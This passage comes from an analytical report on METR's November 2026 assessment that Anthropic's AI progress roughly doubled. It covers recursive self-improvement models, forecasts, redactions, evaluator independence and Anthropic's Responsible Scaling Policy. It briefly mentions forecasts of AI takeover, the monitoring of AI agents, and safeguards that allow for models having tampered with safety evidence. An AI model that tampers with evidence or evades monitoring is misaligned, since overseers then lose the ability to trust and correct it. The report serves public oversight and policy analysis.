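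Kwa wrote in July, before Anthropic reported its 45-fold figure for the third quarter. With that figure, his simplest formula gives √45, or 6.7, within Cotra's range of 4 to 9. But 45 is far from *e*², so the coincidental cancellation no longer happens, and the assumptions that gave 2.75 and 2.91 now give 3.7 and 12. The lower figure would require AI to make coding about 550 times as fast, which is hard to believe. Padding and low-value code may also have increased since the spring, especially if people no longer have time to read what their agents write.

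### When experiments are the limit

Cotra's calculation depends heavily on experiment compute having followed its earlier trend, which Tadepalli doubts. If labour and experiment compute both rise threefold, multipliers arrive three times as fast, and the labour uplift needed is 3 instead of 9. In the easier case, where multipliers have to arrive 2.5 times as fast, an uplift of 2.5 is enough by the same reasoning, which matches Kwa's estimate for early summer. Anthropic's models could then be improving twice as fast even if its staff severely exaggerate their own speed-up.

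Extra machines would matter even more if labour can't easily stand in for experiments. Under the square-root rule it always can, at a price. A researcher with a hundred times the labour and no extra machines still finds multipliers ten times as fast, presumably by designing much better experiments. In a stricter version of the model, with equal weights and an elasticity of substitution (the measure of how easily one input replaces the other) of one half, the rate for multipliers is

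2 / (1 + 1/*L*)

times the old one, where *L* is the labour uplift. This stays below 2 however large *L* becomes. Doubling overall progress takes a factor of 2 + *c*/*a*, which is always more than 2, so faster researchers could never bring it about by themselves.

Redwood Research thinks the more forgiving formula is roughly right for increases of less than 30 times, which would cover everything Anthropic's staff have reported. If the stricter formula is more accurate, METR's doubling could have happened only if Anthropic also ran many more experiments than its old trend would predict, or learned more from each one.

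## Whether faster progress will lead to still faster progress

People who see the November warning as a sign of an intelligence explosion usually rely on two claims. One is that AI will soon be able to do all the work of AI research. The other is that progress will then keep getting faster until AI is far better than people at nearly everything (superintelligence). Tom Davidson, who writes for the research group Forethought, treats these claims separately in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He considers METR's assessment strong evidence that full automation is closer than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that an explosion would follow.

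A company could automate all its research and still see its progress slow, because each improvement might be much harder to find than the last. I. J. Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion left out this possibility. AI might also speed up progress by some fixed multiple, with the pace then staying at the new level. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* counts that as recursive self-improvement, along with cases where the gains quickly fade.

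In the first version of *Updates from METR report*, from 12 November, Davidson estimated that full automation would make progress two to three times as fast even without an explosion, and wrote that "we can't handle that."

### How better models could lead to better models

Davidson divides the feedback loop into three stages. Better models give a company more research labour, more labour gives it more total research effort (labour and experiments together), and more effort gives it better models. An explosion requires the loop to keep speeding up even if the company gets no more chips.

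METR's findings changed Davidson's mind most about labour. Anthropic's index rose in one year by about two years' worth of ordinary progress. He would have expected a rise of that size to bring much less extra labour than the doubling in pace seems to require. But METR did not publish a direct measurement of labour. The large estimates come from staff reports and from calculations such as Cotra's, which start from the doubling and assume that AI caused it. If hiring or extra machines caused much of the doubling, better models have given Anthropic less labour than Davidson thinks.

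Whether more labour increases research effort depends on how long researchers have to wait for computers. Davidson has seen economists endorse the strongest bottleneck view, that speeding up one input to research makes little difference because the slower input limits progress. He first wrote that METR's findings ruled this out, since the pace of progress had doubled without faster growth in compute. Six days later, he revised the article to say only that they counted against the most extreme version. The weaker claim is right, because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in the compute used for experiments. A doubling is also too small to test the view he finds more plausible, that progress will reach several times today's pace before a shortage of compute stops it from accelerating further.

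Davidson also thinks that a given amount of effort improves models slightly more than he used to believe. Part of the speed-up in late 2025 seems to have come from progress getting easier, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than from more research. He argues that anyone who doubts AI's role in the doubling has to put more weight on this explanation, unless hiring or experiment compute also grew faster. But reinforcement learning will strengthen the loop permanently only if researchers keep finding similar methods, because once its easy gains run out, the same effort will improve models less again.

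He concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress, but not overwhelmingly, and that "it could still go either way".

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn a loop much like Davidson's into a formula. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep it going without any growth in staff, training compute or other outside inputs. The condition is

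*x* × *y* × *z* > 1

where

- *x* is the growth rate of the accumulated compute multipliers divided by the growth rate of research effort, which is low when ideas quickly get harder to find;
- *y* is the proportional increase in research effort that comes with one more point on the ECI, so that 0.1 means 10% more;
- *z* is the number of points models gain when the accumulated compute multipliers grow 2.7-fold.

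The paper puts *x* at about 1, because it estimates that multipliers and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. It puts *z* at about 6.5, based on Epoch's data on compute and scores. The loop therefore sustains itself if *y* is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. In the paper's example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

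The paper, published in September, estimated that the real figure was lower. Between February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still in doubt, and Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. If AI multiplied research effort by four over that stretch, as Anthropic's staff reported in the spring, each point raised effort by about 9%, which makes *x* × *y* × *z* about 0.6. According to the paper, the staff's figure was very likely too high, in which case the loop was weaker still.

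To see how a loop can fade, suppose a company with a fixed staff and a fixed supply of chips doubles the efficiency of its methods in six months, raising its models' scores by about 4.5 points. In the simplest version of the model, with *x* at 1, the next doubling takes twice as much research effort. If each point increases the company's research effort by 9%, 4.5 points multiply it by only 1.47. The company's models keep improving, but the next doubling takes about 8 months, the one after that 11, and the one after that 15.

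If each point instead brings 20% more effort, the same 4.5 points bring 2.27 times as much effort. That is more than the company needs, so the next doublings take 5.3, 4.6 and 4.1 months. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 50 months, though a real company would run into some limit first. Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion this way, as capabilities going to infinity in finite time.

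Real companies also keep adding staff and chips, so even a weak loop speeds up their progress. Suppose those additions are worth 10 points a year and the product is 0.5. The 10 points make research productive enough to gain another 5, those 5 bring 2.5 more, and so on, for a total of 20 points a year, so the pace doubles and then stays constant. With a product of 0.9, the total would be 100 points a year, and with a product of 1 or more, it would have no limit.

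A feedback loop with half the strength needed to sustain itself would therefore eventually produce a doubling like the one METR found. A much stronger loop would also produce a doubling before going further, so the doubling alone doesn't show which kind Anthropic has.

Newer figures don't settle the question either. If Cotra's tenfold labour uplift built up during the year in which Anthropic's index rose about 29 points, labour grew by about 8% per point, roughly half of what the condition requires. The shortfall is larger for research effort as a whole, because labour is only part of it. But growth per point may have been faster recently than the year's average. If the uplift went from 3 to 10 over the last 8 of those points, labour grew by about 16% per point over that stretch. A point on Anthropic's index may also represent more or less progress than a point on Epoch's.

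Cunningham and colleagues expect *y* to keep rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### Machines and scale

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica. Davidson notes that METR wasn't confident of this, and that Anthropic redacted the analysis of several bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how thoroughly METR examined them. METR's conclusion also covers only a year, and some limits might not appear until progress is several times faster than it is today.

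Compute for experiments is the most likely of these limits. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, but if it keeps growing, agents and experiments will compete for the same chips.

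Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines this obstacle and the months it can take to train each new generation of models. Its main reply is that better methods also make experiments and training runs more efficient. With a compute multiplier of two, a company can run twice as many experiments on models as good as last year's. This helps only if researchers can still learn what they need from experiments on last year's scale. If they have to test every idea on models close to the newest and largest, experiments grow as fast as the models do. Cunningham and colleagues say nobody knows whether such large tests are necessary.

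Better models also bring in revenue that companies can spend on more chips. This second feedback loop is already running within individual companies, and it could support an acceleration that AI research alone couldn't. But it is slower, because chips, data centres and power supplies take time to build. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

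A separate worry is that some improvements in method work only on very large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and others, who found that methods for pretraining had improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. As an extreme case, they consider a formula in which capability equals

min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *A* is the quality of the methods and *T* is training compute. If *T* is 10, improving *A* from 5 to 10 raises capability from 50 to 100. Improving it further, from 10 to 20, does nothing until the company has more compute. A company whose AI researchers had invented brilliant methods would still have to wait for its next data centre.

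METR's doubling is weak evidence on this question, because Anthropic's training compute was growing the whole time. Gundlach's result can also be read in a way that is more favorable to an explosion. Researchers may have found methods suited to large models because their companies kept buying more compute and rewarded such methods. With a fixed supply of chips, they might look for different improvements, and AI systems doing research could do the same.

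### Judgement and tasks that are hard to grade

In June, Anthropic's Favaro and Clark said choosing what to work on was the part of research where Claude was still well behind people. The gap has narrowed quickly. Cunningham and colleagues report that in Anthropic's own comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat people 64% of the time in April, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

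Better judgement would also ease the shortage of machines, because choosing better experiments can substitute for running more of them. By Greenblatt's formula, a model that got twice as much out of every experiment would speed up software progress to about 1.37 times the old rate, the same as doubling the compute for experiments.

The biggest decisions may be harder for AI to make well, because there are fewer examples to learn from. When a lab chooses which of several approaches to use for a large training run, it takes months to find out whether the choice was right, and few people get to make that choice often.

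This fits METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. A model can win most comparisons of research decisions while people still run the most important work. It is unclear how long people will keep that role, since Claude quickly went from winning half of those comparisons to winning nearly two thirds.

Tasks that are hard to grade could slow the loop in a similar way. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that much of people's work is less tidy and harder to check than benchmark tasks. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), published in the spring, Greenblatt predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would complete half of some software tasks that take people years or even decades, as long as the results were easy to check and the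 tasks needed few new ideas. Yet he put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, so he evidently didn't expect success on huge, checkable tasks to carry over to everything else.

A reader of Todd's spring article made the point by analogy, noting that a junior programmer who learns to finish projects that take several weeks can't necessarily plan a product over several years.

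Cunningham and colleagues show how AI's uneven abilities could produce a "growth spurt" that then stalls. Suppose half the compute in a training process goes to a part that AI is good at improving, and the other half to a part where it can't help. If AI makes the first part ten times as efficient, the whole process uses 55% of the compute it did before, making it about 1.8 times as efficient. Even if the first part needed no compute, the total gain would only be twofold. Progress would be very fast until the gains from the first part ran out, and would then depend on the other half. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and less with new model designs.

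But the feedback loop requires only the abilities that improve AI. Models could get better at AI research at an accelerating rate while improving at an ordinary pace in fields where work is harder to grade. The difficulty of grading some work is therefore a better reason to doubt that an acceleration would quickly transform the economy than to doubt that it could happen inside an AI company.

### Forecasts since METR's assessment

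Cotra makes the boldest forecast. She writes that if acceleration compounds, what she calls a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She reasons that researchers who can already do a year's work in a month will soon have better models, which will let them do it even faster. In the formula, this is the case where the product is comfortably above 1. But she also stresses that ideas get harder to find.

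In Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. This concerns only the first claim, about automation. His dates could be right even if progress then slowed down.

The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during that year, changed its forecast most visibly. Lifland and colleagues now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" at some point in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows things down. They mean roughly an AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up the AI. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They estimate that AI currently makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which puts the world five months ahead of their scenario. They reached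 their dates in several ways:

| Method | When a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
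| Run their full forecasting model, keeping only the runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 times in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

Most of the simple methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, so they don't depend on the loop being strong. That makes the 2027 date less fragile than Cotra's forecast. But the methods share much of their evidence. For instance, Todd and the AI Futures Project both extended Anthropic's own figures on automation, so their matching results aren't independent. The earliest date comes from selected runs of a model that had just failed to predict METR's findings. When the team also required the runs to match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the predicted date moved later.

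Mowshowitz is alarmed, but more cautious than the AI Futures Project. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under 50%". He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He also reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030.

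The record of earlier forecasts is a reason to treat all of these as tentative. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In February, Thomas Kwa of METR described a simple model that predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. That same month, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure later revised to 75%. As recently as August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the team's forecasts had barely changed and that the team felt somewhat more confident in them. At that time Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the team, gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

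Nearly all these forecasters underestimated AI progress in 2026. Some may still be catching up with the evidence, but a large revision within days of a single assessment, most of whose evidence is redacted, could also be an overreaction. People with more inside knowledge had shorter timelines earlier. In May, Clark (2026) reluctantly estimated in *Automating AI Research*, using public information, that there was at least a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. As a co-founder of Anthropic, he had a stake in the answer.

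### The sceptics

In June, after Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quoted two academics who doubted the idea. Mark Riedl, a professor of computing at Georgia Tech, had complained that the big AI companies were all joining a "hype train". Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, thought the growing amount of code written by AI showed that the technology was helpful, but not that it was "a great leap". He thought progress might or might not speed up.

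They had good reasons at the time. Anthropic's main public evidence was the volume of code, which greatly overstates the effect on research, and the company had just filed confidentially to go public. History supports a stronger version of their case. Cunningham and colleagues note that most technologies have probably contributed to their own improvement. Yet industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research effort just to keep progress steady. By this argument, it is normal for a technology to help improve itself, as AI does, and anyone who predicts an explosion has to explain why AI is different. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that a larger role for AI in research doesn't by itself demonstrate sustained self-improvement.

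One reply is that METR measured the models, not the code, so Giansiracusa's objection doesn't apply to a doubling in the pace at which test scores rise. "Maybe things will speed up" has also turned out to be too cautious about Anthropic. The other reply is that AI might differ from earlier technologies because a better model adds research effort directly. A better strain of wheat doesn't do the work of breeding the next one, so in farming *y* is close to zero and research effort grows only when somebody hires more researchers. Whether AI adds enough research effort depends on the size of *y*, and the published estimates still favour the sceptics.

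Since November, the more detailed objections have concerned what caused the doubling. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic mainly caught up with OpenAI's use of reinforcement learning, the company may have sped up once, with no reason to expect it to do so again. Davidson replies that a sceptic who accepts the doubling still has to raise their estimate for some part of the loop, because the same effort has produced more progress than anyone expected.

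That reply doesn't answer Tadepalli, who attributes much of the doubling to additional experiment compute. If he is right, Anthropic made more progress because it used more resources, which would have happened even with a weak loop. The pace could then keep rising only as long as the company could keep adding compute.

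## What outsiders can check

Anyone can look up the scores of Anthropic's released models, read the unreleased models' scores off METR's graph and redo the calculations, as dprkay did. If the scores on the graph are right, this is enough to test whether the models have been improving faster. Outsiders can't use it to check what caused the speed-up or to test Anthropic's expectations for its next models, which the company cited on 10 November when it said it had met its threshold. On those points, the public depends on what METR saw and how much of it Anthropic let METR publish.

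### The terms of METR's access

In September Amodei promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team had begun to receive it by 15 October. But Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the METR staff who studied acceleration could not search the company's systems freely and that Anthropic refused some of their requests for data.

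Brinsa writes that they still got more than METR had expected. Mowshowitz quotes METR's own list, which includes training compute broken down by domain, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts of a future model's results.

METR did not ask to test the unreleased models itself. In a smaller evaluation that summer, it had ten business days to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, and Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks (METR, 2026). Ten days with one new model would have revealed little about a trend of more than two years, so a small team had good reason to spend its time elsewhere. As a result, however, METR took the internal models' scores from Anthropic's records, and those scores are the best evidence that the speed-up was more than a single jump at Mythos Preview.

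METR alone chose its methods and reached its conclusions. Anthropic could redact any non-public information before publication. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material.

METR had worked under weaker terms only weeks before. For Mythos 5.1, it drafted a summary that Anthropic could edit, then approved the result. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic did not veto it or redact anything, but the reviewers had worked only from the internal version of the Risk Report, so they had far less confidential information to reveal. The November assessment had stronger protections but lost much more of its evidence, probably because METR had seen so much more.

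### What Anthropic blacked out

METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard even to describe without giving away the secret. Bot Mutiny and Radar Digital both list the main kinds of missing evidence, which affect some claims much more than others:

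| Claim | What anyone can examine | What Anthropic withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Its models are improving about twice as fast as before | METR's graph of AECI scores, and Epoch's scores for released models | Intermediate measures from training |
| AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration | Staff remarks and polls, and Anthropic's figures on code | Detailed estimates of AI's contribution, and estimates of algorithmic progress |
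| No obvious bottleneck will prevent further acceleration over the next year | METR's conclusion | Details of the bottlenecks METR considered |
| Future models will meet the threshold | Anthropic's statement of 10 November | Forecasts for future models |

The evidence is therefore thinnest for the claims most relevant to an intelligence explosion. A doubling caused by AI would be much more worrying than one caused by a single new training method, but outsiders can't examine most of what METR used to tell the two apart.

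Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This is easy to believe for estimates of algorithmic progress, because a rival that learned which stage of training had improved most would know where to look for improvements. People who fear a race between AI companies also have a reason to want such details kept secret, whether or not they care about Anthropic's profits.

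The argument for secrecy is weaker for the estimates of AI's contribution. Nobody could learn how to train a model from a percentage alone, though they might from the analysis behind it. Anthropic also let METR publish its 80% guess, so the secret must have been in the supporting detail, not the rough size of the estimate.

METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. According to Brinsa, METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal." Publishing everything would have let outsiders argue over the same data. A sceptic like Tadepalli, for example, could have looked up whether experiment compute grew faster after October 2025, instead of inferring it from incentives. Publication would not have ended the argument, since METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the hidden evidence.

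Anthropic could answer that question without revealing how many chips it owns by publishing the compute it uses for experiments as an index, with 2024 set at 100. Rivals would learn the growth rate but not the amount. The growth rate has some commercial value, but probably much less than a description of a training method.

### The Risk Reports of February and August

Anthropic's Risk Reports are its regular public account of these dangers, and METR has now criticised two of them for different reasons.

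In February Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, automating research in any field. METR responded in May, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion," in large part because of the small staff survey. METR still agreed with the conclusion, for reasons Anthropic had not given. METR had tested the model itself, and since the model's release nobody had publicly reported that it had automated an important field of research.

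Anthropic was probably right about the risk, but its published argument didn't show it. METR recommended larger surveys with more finely graded answers and asked for evidence that would give earlier notice of a speed-up. Anthropic planned changes, and METR wrote a second review to cover them. In it, METR noted that the report relied substantially on nonpublic evidence, including internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had not examined whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

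Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August, two days after METR's team had started work. The 186-page report covers the period up to 15 July. This time Anthropic used leading indicators of acceleration, the kind of evidence METR had asked for. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic called the risk from automated research low, but with noticeably less conviction than before, and that Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated.

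Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported this to investors the same day. The private version expressed less certainty, and METR calculated that one leading indicator in it implied an acceleration of 1.97.

At 1.97 times the old pace, a company makes 23.6 months of ordinary progress in a year, about eleven days short of the 24 months that a full doubling gives. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to detect that difference. Someone reading only the public sentence could not have told whether Anthropic meant 1.2 or 1.97, and would probably not have guessed that the company thought it might already be past 2.

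METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as Chan and Huamani report. The criticism is fair, although the public sentence was not false. Anthropic's best guess was just below two, and 1.97 came from only one indicator. But the public sentence omitted how close and uncertain the call had been, which readers most need to know about a threshold.

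The usual reason for redactions doesn't explain this omission well, because a single ratio contains no method for a rival to copy. Anthropic also had the right to remove non-public information from METR's November review, but the review still included the 1.97 figure. Either Anthropic decided within three months that the number was no longer sensitive, or it had another reason to omit it in August. Anthropic gave METR the private version, so it wasn't hiding the uncertainty from its reviewer.

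The public waited 83 days for the correction. If Anthropic was by then moving at twice its old pace, it made as much progress in those 83 days as it used to make in about five and a half months. Brinsa argues that such delays become more serious once models help build their successors, because oversight has to happen between an advance inside the company and its disclosure. Reports issued every six months may be too infrequent for a technology that changes quickly.

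The Risk Report also revealed an internal system, Model 2, which Anthropic did not plan to release. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 scored only 1.5 points higher than Claude Mythos 5 on the AECI, about a month's progress at the old rate. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8% against 50.3% for Mythos 5. He guesses that Anthropic built it for internal work and neglected many general skills. If so, the AECI could miss some of the improvement that matters most for further acceleration, and customers cannot try Model 2 themselves.

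Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public purpose, can request an outside review of a Risk Report. Mowshowitz points out that it did not do so in August, and thinks it should next time. METR reviewed the section on automated research because Anthropic's management allowed it to. A request from the trust would have set a useful precedent for times when management is less willing to allow a review.

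### How independent METR is

METR's work took the equivalent of two and a half people eleven weeks, or about half a person-year. In that time METR had to understand how one of the world's largest AI developers trains its models, separate several causes of a speed-up that the company's own staff disagreed about, and negotiate what it could publish. That the effort was so small is a reason to take METR's error bars seriously.

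In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, too many ties to the company and no powers that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would usually have to step aside.

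A member of METR's team had also discussed a job with Anthropic and declined its offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that member's work. This was a sensible precaution, but one person can have a lot of influence on such a small team. Someone who hoped to work at Anthropic might be less critical of its redactions, but would not clearly gain from a higher or lower estimate of its speed.

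The objection about powers is stronger, because Anthropic used its powers during the assessment. METR had planned to check how the company divided its compute between safety work and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through. METR had not yet reached any conclusion, so the company was not suppressing a finding. But Anthropic knows how it divides its compute and could have guessed what METR would find.

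The decision looks worse given what Anthropic proposed in September. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three measures that would help the public follow the pace of progress, including the allocation of compute. Anthropic wrote that embedded outside evaluators would monitor such measures. It published its own snapshot of the figures and may still let someone verify them. For now, the public has to rely on the company's own account of how much of its compute goes to safety.

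METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future. This gives it a reason to be polite, and readers can't know what it chose not to write. But it still wrote that Anthropic had understated the acceleration in August, that most of its best evidence was missing from the November assessment, and that the company had cancelled part of the work. I therefore doubt that METR simply wrote what Anthropic wanted. Gyges is still right that METR can't check anything Anthropic declines to show it.

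### McCandlish's answer and the call for a subpoena

Sam McCandlish, the Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted much of what METR had found. He also conceded that the redactions made its work harder to check, according to Brinsa, but defended them because the hidden details had commercial value and might help rival labs speed up.

Those two reasons would justify different amounts of secrecy. If the danger is that rivals will speed up, Anthropic could still show the evidence to people who don't build AI models, such as government scientists bound by confidentiality. It has less reason to show anyone if it is protecting its business. McCandlish's reply doesn't make clear how much of the hidden material is withheld for each reason.

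The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports this. He praises the company for allowing the investigation and would accept the redactions if there were no other way to get a report. But he thinks Congress should want to see the full version, along with everything else that Anthropic and Amodei "know and really think" about the subject.

A subpoena would remove the main weakness of METR's position, which is that Anthropic can simply decline requests it dislikes. A committee could also take evidence in private, which would largely address the concern about helping rivals. It could ask for internal forecasts and for messages about the wording of the August report, which a technical evaluator would not normally think to collect.

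But members of Congress would receive the same ambiguous data that had divided METR's team. Without technical staff, they would probably have to ask METR, or similar experts, what it meant. Committees also leak, and a company that expects a subpoena has reason to write less down and invite fewer outsiders in. The proposal therefore seems more useful for finding out what Anthropic believed than how fast AI is progressing.

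### Whether the warning is marketing

People already suspected that Anthropic's warnings were advertising before the November filing. When the company published figures in June on how much of its code Claude wrote, Tom's Hardware pointed out that the figures were self-reported and unaudited, and that Anthropic had published them days after filing to go public.

Anthropic's two statements about its threshold, and METR's assessment between them, all appeared in November, in the 17 days before the shares began trading. Investors have a reason to pay more for a company's stock if they learn that its products are improving twice as fast as before and are being used to help build their successors. The redactions also left METR's headline figure in place while removing much of the information a sceptic would need to challenge it.

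Several facts count against the charge that Anthropic was trying to excite investors. Buyers can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so inventing an estimate would have risked costly lawsuits. METR took no fee, decided its own conclusions and had not expected to find much acceleration. And in August, when a draft of the prospectus had been with the regulator for over two months, Anthropic gave the public a less impressive account than the one in its private report, leaving out the figure of "roughly two" that a company trying to excite investors would have included.

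Arguing that Anthropic was modest in August so that people would believe it in November treats both low and high figures as marketing. Nothing the company published could then count against the charge of marketing.

A more plausible suspicion is that Anthropic wrote whatever was convenient at the time. Staying below the threshold in August spared it a difficult announcement, and crossing it in November gave it a good story just before the sale. I think this is possible, but legal caution could also explain the November sentence. Anthropic reviewed METR's text for redactions before publication, so it presumably knew that an outside evaluator was about to describe a doubling. If its prospectus had omitted this, buyers whose shares later fell would have had an obvious complaint. A careful lawyer would have wanted the sentence in the filing before METR published, and Anthropic included it three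 days before.

That explanation makes the warning look more like legal caution than salesmanship, but it doesn't show that the warning is true. Outsiders also can't infer Anthropic's motive from the scores of its next models, because the company may have been honestly mistaken if the pace falls back to normal next year, and may still have welcomed the publicity if the pace doubles again.

Comparing the filing with what Anthropic's forecasters were telling one another in late October would settle the question of motive. If they put the acceleration at about two and expected more, the company told investors roughly what it believed. If their estimates were well below that, or if somebody raised them without new evidence as the sale approached, that would largely prove the charge. Congress could subpoena records of those discussions, and shareholders might obtain them in a lawsuit.

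A second assessor would help establish whether the speed-up is real. Anthropic also works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture, and in October it was in early talks with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A team without METR's social ties could check whether the same data led it to the same figures, though it too would see only what Anthropic chose to provide.

A similar study at OpenAI would be more informative, because if it found that AI was speeding up research there by a comparable amount, Anthropic's share sale could not explain the result. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that he supported giving independent evaluators employee-like access, Chan and Huamani report. METR and Redwood Research have already completed a three-week exercise inside the company to find gaps in how it monitors its AI agents, according to Bot Mutiny.

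## What the threshold commits Anthropic to, and the calls to slow down

When the acceleration threshold is met, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mainly requires the company to explain the risks publicly, in some cases let outsiders check its reasoning, and continue with safeguards it had already planned. It doesn't require Anthropic to stop or slow its work. The company's chief executive has asked Congress and the rest of the industry for much more than the policy requires.

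### What Anthropic must publish, and when

The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive together decide whether a risk assessment is good enough for development to go ahead. Anthropic has to discuss any crossing of the threshold in its next Risk Report, but the policy doesn't require an immediate announcement. Anthropic promises a report every three to six months. The last came out on August 14, so the next is due by mid-February 2027.

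In that report, Anthropic has to state whether it thinks it has crossed a threshold, whether its safeguards meet the standard it recommends to the industry at that level, and why the benefits of continuing justify the risks. If the case for continuing relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create much the same danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report. Otherwise, they learn of it only after the two executives have approved it.

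A shorter deadline applies to models that Anthropic uses internally. If it determines that such a model could pose significantly greater risks from automated research than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The determination of 10 November didn't clearly trigger this deadline, because Anthropic based it on the overall pace of progress and on future models.

The rule on outside review has a similar gap. Anthropic must complete a full review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. It defines a highly capable model as one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. On a strict reading, the company has crossed that threshold but none of its models has, so it doesn't have to complete a review yet. That position would be awkward to defend in February, and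 the trust can demand a review anyway.

Reviewers would see the whole report except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. Anthropic would ask them to comment publicly within 30 days and to say whether its redactions were reasonable. Reviewers could not have a financial stake in the company or be a relative, partner or housemate of anyone who works there. In some respects these terms are better than METR's in November, but the reviewers would be judging a document Anthropic had written, while METR studied some of the underlying data.

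### Plans for the company, recommendations for everyone

The policy lists two sets of safeguards for this threshold. Anthropic says it expects to carry out the first set whatever its competitors do. The second set describes what Anthropic thinks every leading developer should be able to show, and the company says it cannot commit to meeting that standard on its own.

| Danger | Anthropic's plan | Its recommendation to the industry |
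|---|---|---|
| Theft of a model | Ambitious research projects on security | A strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not steal a model and cause a catastrophe with it |
| Insiders | Logs of all critical development work, which AI searches for threats | A strong argument that staff with the fullest access, including the chief executive, would get no significant help in causing one |
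| Models with harmful goals | Regular tests of how Claude behaves, including study of its inner workings | A strong argument that models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, allowing for AI having tampered with the evidence |
| Misuse by customers | In-house testers who find jailbreaks (ways around the safeguards) better than its outside bug hunters do | Safeguards that even well-funded attackers could not reliably get around |

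The difference is largely between doing the work and showing that it is enough. Anthropic could run its security projects, keep its logs and test its models as planned, and still be unable to make any of the arguments in the last column. It would then have to report the shortfall but could continue.

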